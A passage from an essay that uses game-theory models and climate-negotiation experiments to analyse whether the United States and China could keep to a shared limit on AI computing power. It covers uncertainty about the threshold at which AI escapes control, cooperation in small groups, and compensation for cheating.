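When both states know the threshold, neither gains by exceeding the limit alone, so they only need to trust each other. When the range of possible thresholds is wider than 60 units, each does better by exceeding the limit whatever its rival does, which returns them to a prisoner's dilemma. Uncertainty about the size of the disaster does not have this effect. If the harm were equally likely to be 40 or 80, for example, the expected payoffs would stay the same.

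Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found this pattern in the laboratory in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*. Participants who knew the threshold were virtually certain to act together to avoid it, even if they did not know how severe the consequences would be, but cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the amount of uncertainty about the threshold. As their theory predicted, behaviour changed sharply around a dividing line, and participants cooperated when uncertainty was small but failed to when it was large.

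In related experiments, groups that faced an uncertain threshold pledged less than they had proposed and then contributed less than they had pledged. They still cooperated more than groups with no threshold. Groups also did better when members showed early on that they were willing to share the burden.

Nobody knows how much computing power would produce an AI that escapes human control, so the last column is closer to the present situation. Joint safety research that narrowed the range could strengthen a limit without making either government more patient. This differs from the earlier result, in which a test could undermine a limit by showing how much more capability was needed to win the prize, because the research would show what level was dangerous. If the same level could bring either the prize or a loss of control, the effect would depend on which the governments thought more likely.

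### Two AI powers instead of 200 polluters

With two leading AI powers, free-riding by outsiders is less of a problem than it is for the climate, at least at first. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) uses evolutionary game theory to study whether AI developers will follow ethical guidelines. It finds that cooperation is more likely in small groups, when it requires little sacrifice and when people think the risk of failure is high. A US–China limit would involve a small group, but it could require great sacrifice, and the two governments may not agree about the risk.

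If a third country caught up, Washington and Beijing could try to bring it into their agreement by giving only members access to chips and AI services, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-members.

The climate models are a poorer guide to what a state can gain by cheating. Greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere, so the stock harms the country that emitted them along with everyone else, whereas a state that breaks an AI limit keeps the capability it builds. A country that burns extra coal for a year gets cheaper energy, but it gains no power to stop others from burning coal the next year. No polluter wins lasting dominance by emitting first, so every punishment in these models remains available after a breach.

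Penance is also riskier with AI. If China cheated and then had to hold back while the United States raced, the punishment might give the United States a decisive advantage. China could reasonably refuse, even if it regretted the breach. The two governments could reduce this danger by agreeing that a cheater would compensate the other side in some other way, such as with trade concessions or surrendered chips. At δ = 0.8, compensation worth 2.5 in the next round would cancel the gain of 2 from one round of cheating, and both states could keep to the limit while the cheater compensated the other.
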